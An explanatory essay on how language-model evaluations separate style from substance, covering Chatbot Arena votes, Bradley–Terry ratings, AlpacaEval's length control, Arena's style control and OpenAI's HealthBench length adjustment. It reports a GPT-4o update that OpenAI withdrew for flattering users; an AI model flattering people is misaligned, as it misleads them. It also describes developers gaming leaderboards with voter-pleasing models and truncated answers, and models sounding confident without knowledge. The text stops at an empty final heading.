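# Separating style from substance when evaluating language models

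## How model answers are graded and where style gets in

Developers compare language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a question or an instruction, by giving them the same tasks and grading the results. A program can grade a multiple-choice question because it has one right answer. But much of what people ask a chatbot is open-ended. A request to explain a tax rule or plan a week of meals has many acceptable answers, and nobody can list them all in advance. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the older automatic measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, do not work for such questions. A person or another model has to read the answer and judge how good it is.

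An opinion of an answer mixes judgments of its substance and its style. Substance is what the answer asserts and covers, including whether its claims are true, relevant and complete. Style is how the answer presents that content, including its length, formatting, tone, fluency and apparent confidence. A grader is any person, program or other language model that scores answers. It has a style bias if it prefers one presentation over another when the content is the same. It is reasonable for a reader to like clear writing, but a score that came partly from headings and bullet points is misleading when people treat it as a measure of accuracy.

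### Four ways to grade an open-ended answer

To see how the grading methods differ, suppose someone asks two models in what year and field Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize. One model replies "1903, physics," which is correct. The other writes, under a bold heading: "Marie Curie, one of the most celebrated scientists in history, won her first Nobel Prize in 1911. The award, in chemistry, honoured her discovery of radium and polonium and secured her place as a pioneer for women in science." This is wrong because the 1911 prize was her second. The mistake is easy to miss because nearly everything else in the paragraph is true.

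People can simply choose between the two answers. The best-known system of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read replies from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for a choice instead of a mark because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, while anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to choose the answer that "best fits your needs" and lets them decide how much accuracy should count. A voter who knows Curie's dates will pick the terse answer. But someone who asks because they want to learn the dates probably doesn't know them, and has little to go on except presentation.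 If 70% of voters were in that position and judged by presentation, the wrong answer would win.

A language model can take the voter's place, in which case it is usually called a judge. Zheng and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. GPT-4, a strong model at the time, agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The method spread quickly because a judge costs far less than a panel of people. Human raters in the study received instructions very similar to the judge's. They were asked to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give a single verdict. On the Curie question, the terse answer is more accurate but has less depth and detail, and the instructions include no rule for weighing these against each other. A judge that knows the date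 will probably choose correctly, but this isn't certain, since GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong arithmetic in answers to problems it solved correctly when asked separately. A judge can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. It might give the terse answer a 6 for being right but thin, and the polished one an 8 if it missed the wrong date or a 3 if it noticed.

A rubric breaks the verdict up. It is a written list of criteria, and the grader scores each one separately. In the version that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the judge gives a yes or a no on every criterion, and each question can have a list of its own. A rubric for the Curie question might have four lines:

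- gives the year as 1903
- gives the field as physics
- says what the prize was for
- reads as a complete reply

The terse answer passes the first two and fails the others. The polished answer fails the first two and passes the last. It also passes the third if the grader is lenient about which prize it describes, and then, with equal weights, both answers score two out of four. A reader can tell which answer to trust from the separate lines but not from the total.

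In the remaining method, the grader, which may be a program or a judge, compares the answer with a reference answer known to be correct. Here "1903, physics" scores 1 and the polished paragraph scores 0, and the heading makes no difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer for factual tasks in which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The method requires somebody to know the right answer beforehand, and Chiang and colleagues note that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard to establish or does not exist. Checking only for correctness also gives a correct answer that nobody can follow the same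 score as a correct answer with a good explanation.

### From votes to a rating

One vote between two answers says little about the models behind them. To turn many votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for any contest between pairs. It assigns each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins a vote is

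P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The chance is one half when the strengths are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows but never reaches it. The formula depends only on the difference between strengths, so the analyst can set any one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 90 against C, but nobody has compared A with C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so the difference in their strengths is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, a difference of about 0.69. Setting C's strength at zero puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.79. The formula then gives A a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−1.79), or about 86%, of beating C. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so with hundreds of models a computer searches for the set of strengths that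 makes the recorded votes most probable.

Before adopting this method, Arena used Elo ratings, the chess system, in which every game shifts a player's rating and recent games count for more. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that launched the site, explains that the method changed because most language models stay the same once released, so the order of the votes should not matter. The new fit counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The published numbers still follow the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) dated 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Leaving aside the corrections that Arena builds into its ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead means that it should beat Gemini 4 Argon about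 51% of the time. It should beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, about 78% of the time.

A rating of this kind is a preference score, so "strength" means whatever wins votes. A vote for the 1911 answer moves the ratings as much as a vote for the 1903 answer. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Collecting more votes reduces random error, but it does not remove the effect of a taste that most voters share.

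The formula can include corrections. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in one of the site's modes voters tended to favour the answer on the left of the screen. Arena added a term for this to the fit so that the advantage would not be counted as part of a model's strength. Style control likewise adds terms for features of presentation.

### Where the line is not clean

Style and substance are easy to separate in the Curie example, because either the right or the wrong date could appear in the polished paragraph or in a two-word answer. In many other answers, they can't be separated this way. "Switch off the power, then remove the cover" contains the same two instructions as "Remove the cover, then switch off the power", but only the first is safe. Numbering a list tells the reader that its items come in that order. A hurried reader will see a warning about a dangerous drug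 combination in the first line of an answer but miss the same warning in the ninth paragraph. Length is also hard to classify as style or substance, since a longer answer may be padded or may cover more of what the reader needed.

Hedges are even harder to classify because they affect both style and substance. "The lump is probably harmless" sounds more cautious than "the lump is harmless", but it also makes a weaker claim. If the lump turns out to be malignant, that refutes the second statement but not the first. An experimenter who deletes every "probably" so that all answers sound equally sure has therefore changed their substance. Apparent confidence is purely a matter of style only when the stated degree of certainty stays the same and the manner varies, as when one answer gives a 70% chance briskly and another gives the same 70% apologetically.

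The difficulty of separating style from substance affects both research on graders and rubrics. Zheng and colleagues could not settle whether judges favour their own answers, partly because they saw no easy way to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without also changing its quality. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants that talk to patients, has a separate scale for conversational quality. The scale covers brevity, clarity and neutral tone, but also informativeness, and an assistant gets the lowest mark if its poor communication leaves critical health questions inadequately answered. That rule is sensible for patients, but it means that readers can't tell from a low mark alone whether the problem was the assistant's manner or missing information.

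### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers evaluating machine translation faced the same problem in the 1960s. ALPAC, a US advisory committee, published a sceptical report on the field in 1966. One of its appendices, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), describes a method for scoring translations on two separate nine-point scales. Hutchins (1996) counts it among the appendices that had as much impact as the report itself.

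Carroll called the two qualities intelligibility and fidelity. He considered them conceptually independent, since a translation can read well but misstate the original, or convey its meaning in bad English. He tested 144 sentences from a Russian book, each translated into English three times by people and three times by machine. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian first rated how intelligible a translated sentence was, without seeing any other version. They then read a careful translation of the same sentence and rated how much it added to what they had already understood. If it added a lot, the first translation had low fidelity. Eighteen readers of Russian did the same, but with the original sentence in place of the careful translation.

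On average the two ratings moved together almost perfectly, and they diverged for only a few sentences. Two scales may still be useful, because the agreement came partly from the procedure and partly from the material. A reader who cannot make sense of a sentence will learn a lot from any better version of it, however faithful the first one was. The three machine translations averaged between 4.7 and 5.7 on the intelligibility scale and the three human ones between 7.4 and 8.3, so clumsy English and lost meaning mostly occurred together, in the machine translations. Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning would have made the ratings diverge, but the experiment seems to have contained few of them.

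Later evaluations used a similar pair of scales, called adequacy and fluency. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes a trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency, that separated the two tasks more firmly. To score adequacy, nine readers working only from English took a human translation that the organisers had divided into fragments, and judged how much of each fragment's content appeared in the machine's version. In a second pass, with the fragment marks removed, they scored fluency by judging whether each sentence of the machine's version was well formed. The best possible score was 1. IBM's French system, working with human help, came top on both scales, with 0.86 for adequacy and 0.85 for fluency. A Japanese system from Systran came last on both, with 0.25 and 0.21.

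## The case for one overall preference score

Carroll and the DARPA evaluators split the quality of a translation into two scores, while the founders of Chatbot Arena used a single overall measure. On its conference slides, LMSYS called its measure of success "the ultimate end-to-end metric: human satisfaction". In engineering, an end-to-end test tries out the finished product on its intended job instead of testing the parts. In the slides' example, a visitor sees two replies to a question, one labelled "wrong interpretation" and the other "Correct, well organized", and votes for the second. Nobody asks how much of the vote was for correctness and how much was for organisation, and on this view there is no need to.

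### Why the user's choice should settle it

Those who favour a single score count presentation as part of usefulness, because a correct answer does not help a reader who cannot follow it. LMSYS (2024) made this point when it introduced its correction for style, noting that people respond to how a model says something as well as to what it says. A vote also lets the person who asked the question decide how to weigh clarity against completeness, and that person knows whether they wanted two lines or an essay. With separate scores, anyone choosing a model has to make that trade-off later.

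The other main argument is that a model cannot earn a high score with one narrow skill. Developers can tune a model for a fixed test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data, but Arena's visitors bring their own questions. When LMSYS sorted the site's early questions by topic, it found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the questions. It then compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model, on 30 questions from each of several clusters, using a model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. A model that could do little except chat about films would therefore score close to stronger models on the easy topics but lose to them on the others.

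This all assumes that visitors vote sensibly, which LMSYS tested. It asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 90% of the time for one pair of models and 79% for the other. LMSYS attributed the visitors' lower agreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

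The visitors' votes still favored the better model, but by a smaller margin than the experts' votes. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes against Llama-2-13b and 87% to 89% of the experts'. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76% of the visitors' votes and 83% to 89% of the experts'. This is decent evidence that votes track quality when one model is clearly better. It is weaker evidence for cases where one model is more accurate and the other more polished, because the check did not isolate them.

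### Judges built to reproduce the votes

Votes are slow to collect, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model in a week. Researchers therefore built tests in which a language model judges the answers instead of people. The case for MT-Bench, an early example, was that GPT-4's choices closely matched people's. In a check of 160 Arena battles, GPT-4 agreed with visitors' votes 76% of the time.

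Arena-Hard-Auto followed in 2024. Its makers selected 500 difficult questions that visitors had typed into Arena, using criteria such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. A judge compares each of a model's answers with a fixed opponent's answer, and the model's score is its win rate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard-Auto's results and Arena's human rankings.

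A judge can disagree with a quarter of individual votes and still reproduce the ranking almost perfectly, because scattered disagreements cancel out over hundreds of questions. But if the judge and the voters both favor long, well-formatted answers, that shared preference will account for part of the correlation between their rankings. Agreement with votes is good evidence that a judge can replace voters, but it cannot show that the voters were right.

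### Raters who liked the imitation

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports the best-known case of ratings diverging from accuracy. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of example data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

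The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without most of its knowledge. On standard tests of knowledge and skill, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. Imitating ChatGPT's general conversation did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, but training on ChatGPT-style answers to questions of that kind did.

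The raters were paid workers judging answers to other people's questions, which is not quite Arena's situation, and the models are now old. But the result weakens the argument about narrow skills, because sounding like ChatGPT is a narrow skill that is fairly easy to acquire, and it pleased raters across a wide range of questions. Varied questions protect a score against a model that is good at only one topic, but much less against a style that works on nearly every topic.

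### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that it ranked second. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the score, not the model Meta had released.

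In its response on 8 April, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version to the site and promised firmer rules. On 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal. The released version was still fairly capable. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, places it 15th on an index of general capability, among the 101 models tracked at the time.

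The two versions may have differed in substance as well as style, so style alone may not explain the fall of 30 places. It did account for part of the experimental version's lead. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found that the experimental version dropped in Arena's ranking once they adjusted for length, formatting, emojis and emotional tone. In their data, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though they warn that cheerful answers may also tend to be better ones.

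### Private testing and the best of many versions

Later the same month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena covering two million battles and 243 models. Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions under code names and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

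Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest score probably belongs to a version that was lucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 scores averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 50 about 2.25. To show the size of the error, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

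Arena replied that these two scores were within each other's margins of error, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. Luck alone would produce roughly the same 11 points. On Arena's leaderboard of 18 November 2026, models with 3,000 to 4,000 votes mostly have margins of about 10 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 5 points. The best of 50 equally good versions would be expected to score about 2.25 standard deviations above their average by luck, which is a little over 11 points.

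Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread among the simulated versions arbitrarily. This criticism is fair, since the gain grows in proportion to the spread.

But real versions of a model do differ, and if one scores high because voters truly like its manner, new votes will confirm the score instead of correcting it. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", then "that's a positive thing". Willison objected that the freedom to discard low scores gives companies a strong incentive to game the system and hides how many attempts a good score took. Whether Arena or Willison is right about a particular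 model depends on why voters preferred it, which the score does not show.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers could train models to do better on the site. They trained one base model three times, with none, 30% or 70% of the examples drawn from Arena battles. Its win rate on the Arena-Hard questions against Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the training had not made it more knowledgeable. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of visitors' questions from December 2024 turned up again, word for word, in January, so live voting supplies fewer new questions than its supporters assume.

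Arena answered that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and no human votes, so it does not represent the live site. That reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for judge-based tests. The 98.6% correlation was measured on models as their developers happened to build them, and it may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of data as the test.

Arena has since changed its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Companies may still test several versions privately. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These rules address Meta's substitution and lucky scores. They still allow a company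 to release a model tuned to please voters, and there is no reason to forbid this if the score is meant to measure only preference.

### What the votes can measure

The best defence of a single preference score is that it measures what its publisher says it measures. LMArena, as the site called itself in 2025, promised a leaderboard that would "faithfully reflect our community's preferences by design". Arena's help page of March 2026 says that each leaderboard ranks models "by how often they are preferred". None of the cases above contradicts this, since the crowd workers did like the imitators and visitors did like the experimental Maverick. On this defence, the mistake is made by the customer or journalist who reads the rating as a measure of accuracy. But Arena encourages a broader reading by adding on the same page that the rankings reflect how models perform in practical use.

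The defence is sound, but it gives up part of the original claim. Visitors vote soon after reading the answers, before acting on them by, say, filing a tax return or taking a medicine. Someone who voted for the polished answer about Marie Curie and then repeated it in an exam would probably regret the vote. Satisfaction at the moment of reading is a good test of a joke or a reworded email, because the reader can see everything that matters, but a poor test of a fact the reader can't check. Relying on it can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

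Arena itself has moved away from relying on raw votes. Its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, also uses signs of how the work went, such as whether users downloaded the files or had to ask again. For ordinary text, the main ranking in late 2026 appears to include style control, and Arena keeps a separate ranking without it. According to its changelog, Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit for the search leaderboard as a special case.

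Correcting for style can change an individual model's rank considerably. In Arena's ranking without style control on 27 October 2026, an OpenAI model with about 36,000 votes was 78th, with 1,438 points. In the main ranking three weeks later, what appears to be the same model was 35th, with 1,476. A Xiaomi model with about 4,000 votes fell from 11th to 31st. Google held first place in both rankings.

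## The case for subtracting style statistically

Arena computes its rankings with and without style control from the same votes. The controlled ranking is based on the idea that people's votes reflect quality but are also swayed by style, and that an analyst can estimate the effect of style and remove it. This is possible because no model always writes the same way. Model A may usually write longer answers than model B, but on some questions its answers are shorter. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, a regression, a statistical fit that divides the credit for an outcome among several factors, can assign part of A's success to length. If A's answers were always longer than B's by exactly the same amount, an analyst could not use votes between the two to separate the effect of length from the strength of the model.

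### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

The correction became well known through AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo compared each of the tested model's answers with its own answer and gave the probability that the tested model's was better. The average probability is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers had randomised the order of the two answers but had not corrected for length, because people in their data also preferred long answers.

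Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, length was an easy way to climb it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression with three terms to the judge's choices:

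P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function is the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses for its ratings. The first term, θ, is the model's strength relative to the baseline, the fixed opponent. In the second term, *d* is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly the judge's choice depends on length. In the third, γ is the difficulty of the particular instruction and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76 and an answer two standard deviations longer as only 0.96.

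After the fit, the analyst sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, as if every pair of answers had the same length. The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, B scores 40% against A.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions about detail. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Several open models with much longer answers dropped eight places each, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

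The corrected scores' rank correlation with Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking still reflected voters' preference for long answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge had favored length even more than the voters did, but it does not show that the corrected score measures substance.

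The correction can be cheated. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full-length answers won, and the cut ones lost because they had no content left. The regression had no term for content, so it attributed the losses to length and the correction cancelled them. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The final version penalizes large length effects, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages a model's results when its answer is longer with its results when it is shorter, was far easier to cheat in this way.

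### Arena's style control

In August 2024 Arena's founders applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* starts from two imaginary models, one accurate but terse and the other weaker on facts but long, detailed and attractively formatted. A single score cannot show that each is better in its own way. Arena's Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression with one coefficient for each language model, and style control adds one for each feature of style:

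P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β values are the strengths of the two models. The *z* values are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and the γ values are the effects of those differences on the vote. All the β and γ values are estimated together, but the leaderboard shows only the β values. A win by a long, heavily formatted answer raises a model's strength less than a win by a short, plain one, because the style terms already account for part of the long answer's win.

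LMSYS divides each difference by the total, as (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts of a feature in the two answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens are nearly the same length, and the formula gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but one is twice as long as the other, and the formula gives 20/60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would give both pairs the same value. The two answers about Marie Curie, at 39 and 2 words, have a relative difference of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the coefficients are comparable.

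| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Coefficient, formatting only | Even match after one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 50.6% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 50.5% |

The last column is calculated from the formula, using the coefficients for all four features together. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation longer, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. A model with that advantage in every battle would gain about 43 points on Arena's scale. Length matters far more than the other features and explains part of formatting's apparent effect. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because long answers tend to contain more lists. *WorldPM* (2025), which applied style control to tests of models trained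 to predict human preferences, also found that length had more influence than formatting.

After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (Arena allows models to share a rank.) On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first. These shifts matched what many users already believed, and LMSYS introduced the method by asking why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". This agreement with reputation is weak evidence that the correction is right.

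A feature with a small coefficient can still change a particular model's rank a lot. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, but correcting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The shift depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's use of the feature differs from other models', and Opus probably used much less formatting than most.

### Tone, emojis and waiting time

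The regression can include anything an analyst can measure. The 2025 adjustment for emojis and tone lowered Grok-3 as well as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. To measure tone, Arena had a Gemini model sort the answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time. Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time.

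Arena's explanation is that some visitors type requests such as "Roast me". These visitors asked for a harsh tone, so subtracting its effect would penalise a model for following the instruction. The percentages are also simple win rates, so they partly reflect which models tend to use which tone.

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built by Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. Registered users chat with a model of their choice in Scale's application, which occasionally shows a second answer from an undisclosed model and prompts them to choose the better one. The regression corrects for length, formatting, loading time and any advantage of the model the user was already talking to. Before any correction, answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Correcting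 for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Correcting for style is easy to defend in one case from Scale's data. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned unformatted answers when Scale used them through OpenAI's developer interface. Correcting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. Users had been rating the model lower for something that a different instruction or interface might have fixed.

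Correcting for loading time is harder to justify. Slower answers won more often, and Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models do reason at length before they reply, and in Scale's data this helped Claude models on difficult questions. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and part of that drop may be a penalty for reasoning that improved its answers.

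### Adjusting a health benchmark

OpenAI uses a related correction for scores that don't come from votes. Its HealthBench test measures how models handle realistic health conversations. Physicians write the rubrics, which according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) cover qualities such as accuracy, safety, communication and completeness. HealthBench Professional is a version with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Long answers have an advantage even here, because each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion.

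OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains the adjustment. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rose with length. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers averaging 2,894 characters. That average is 894 characters above the baseline, or 1.788 steps of 500, so the adjustment subtracts 2.6 points and gives a score of 54.0.

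On the other versions of the test, the penalty per 500 characters is 2.99 points for the main HealthBench, 3.92 for a harder selection of cases and only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The adjustment can therefore account for much of a reported improvement. On the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, with the adjustment but only 1.2 points higher without it. The other 2.4 points came from its answers being about 400 characters shorter. Whether those points count as progress depends on whether brevity matters that much to a patient. OpenAI publishes the unadjusted score and the average length beside each adjusted score, so readers can decide for themselves.

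This estimate has a firmer basis than Arena's in one respect, because OpenAI deliberately changed the verbosity rather than relying on natural variation in length. But a model set to write more may add a warning or a useful question along with padding, and the estimated slope includes the points for those additions. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information.

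A straight-line adjustment also makes little sense for very short answers. It would give an empty reply that met no criteria about 12 points on the main HealthBench. A slope estimated from OpenAI's models may not suit other companies' models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a wider collection of health tests, still uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional.

### When the longer answer is also the better one

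The main objection to all these corrections is that length and quality often go together for good reasons. Suppose someone asks about a medicine's side effects. One answer lists two real ones, the other lists five, and the voter prefers the second because it is more complete. The regression includes length but not completeness, so it attributes some of that preference to length. It then lowers every model's score in proportion to how much longer its answers are, even if they are longer because they cover more. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that an unmeasured factor affects both the feature and the outcome.

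LMSYS itself raised this problem when it introduced style control. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make a model's answer both longer and better. Because the data are observational, the analysis can't show how much of the 0.249 coefficient for length reflects a preference for long answers and how much reflects better content.

The best recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes and compared three rankings of 116 models: one uncorrected, one corrected for formatting, and one corrected for formatting, length and features of language such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The full correction moved 36 models by at least ten places. The site's live leaderboard uses its own version of style control, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to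 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The corrected rankings did not move closer to tests of ability that don't depend on votes, as they should have if the corrections had removed mainly bias. The rank correlation with Epoch AI's index of general capability was 0.72 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The ranking corrected for formatting had a lower correlation than the uncorrected one on all seven such tests, although none of the differences was statistically clear.

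This result counts against the claim that style control reveals a model's underlying ability, but it is not decisive. The comparisons covered only 10 to 38 models, and most of the tests concern science, mathematics or programming. Style control could make a ranking a better guide to everyday answers without making it agree more with those tests. The most extreme cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, were also missing from the comparison with Epoch's index.

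One way to reduce confounding is to measure an aspect of quality that the regression leaves out and add it. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) does this for about 128,000 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. A judge scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Among answers with the same accuracy score, one that was a standard deviation longer still won about 60% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 56% from Arena's coefficient, because the two analyses measure length differently. But it does show that long answers don't win only because they contain fewer errors. They may still win because they are more complete, which the accuracy score doesn't measure.

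An experiment could go further by changing the style of an answer while keeping its content. This is easy for formatting, because a program can strip out the headings, bold type and bullet points but leave every word in place. The site can then show each visitor one version or the other at random, and any difference in the win rate comes from the formatting. Length is harder to test, because an experimenter would need one version padded with empty sentences and another extended with useful facts. Comparing both with the original would show how much of a longer answer's advantage comes from length alone.

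*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard the second kind of experiment is. It used answers at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. Always choosing the longer answer would have picked the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges picked the better one in 66.9%. The experimenters then produced new answers with the lengths reversed and asked judges to compare the pairs again. They concluded that even this did not separate a bias for length from real differences in quality, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change the quality in other ways.

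LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them. Even a clean result would leave people to judge whether the effect of style should count as a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had read. If bold type wins votes because it helps readers find the important sentence, it seems wrong to call its effect a bias.

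Supporters of style control have a good reply that doesn't depend on such experiments, which is that a correction reduces what developers gain by padding. Dubois and colleagues point out that length may be a fair sign of quality until developers start to optimise for it. An imperfect correction can therefore be better than none, even if it also lowers the scores of some thorough answers. This argument is stronger for a leaderboard that developers are trying to climb than for one that customers use to find the most thorough model. Publishing rankings with and without the correction, as Arena does and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, at least shows how much a model's position depends on it.

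### What the correction leaves in

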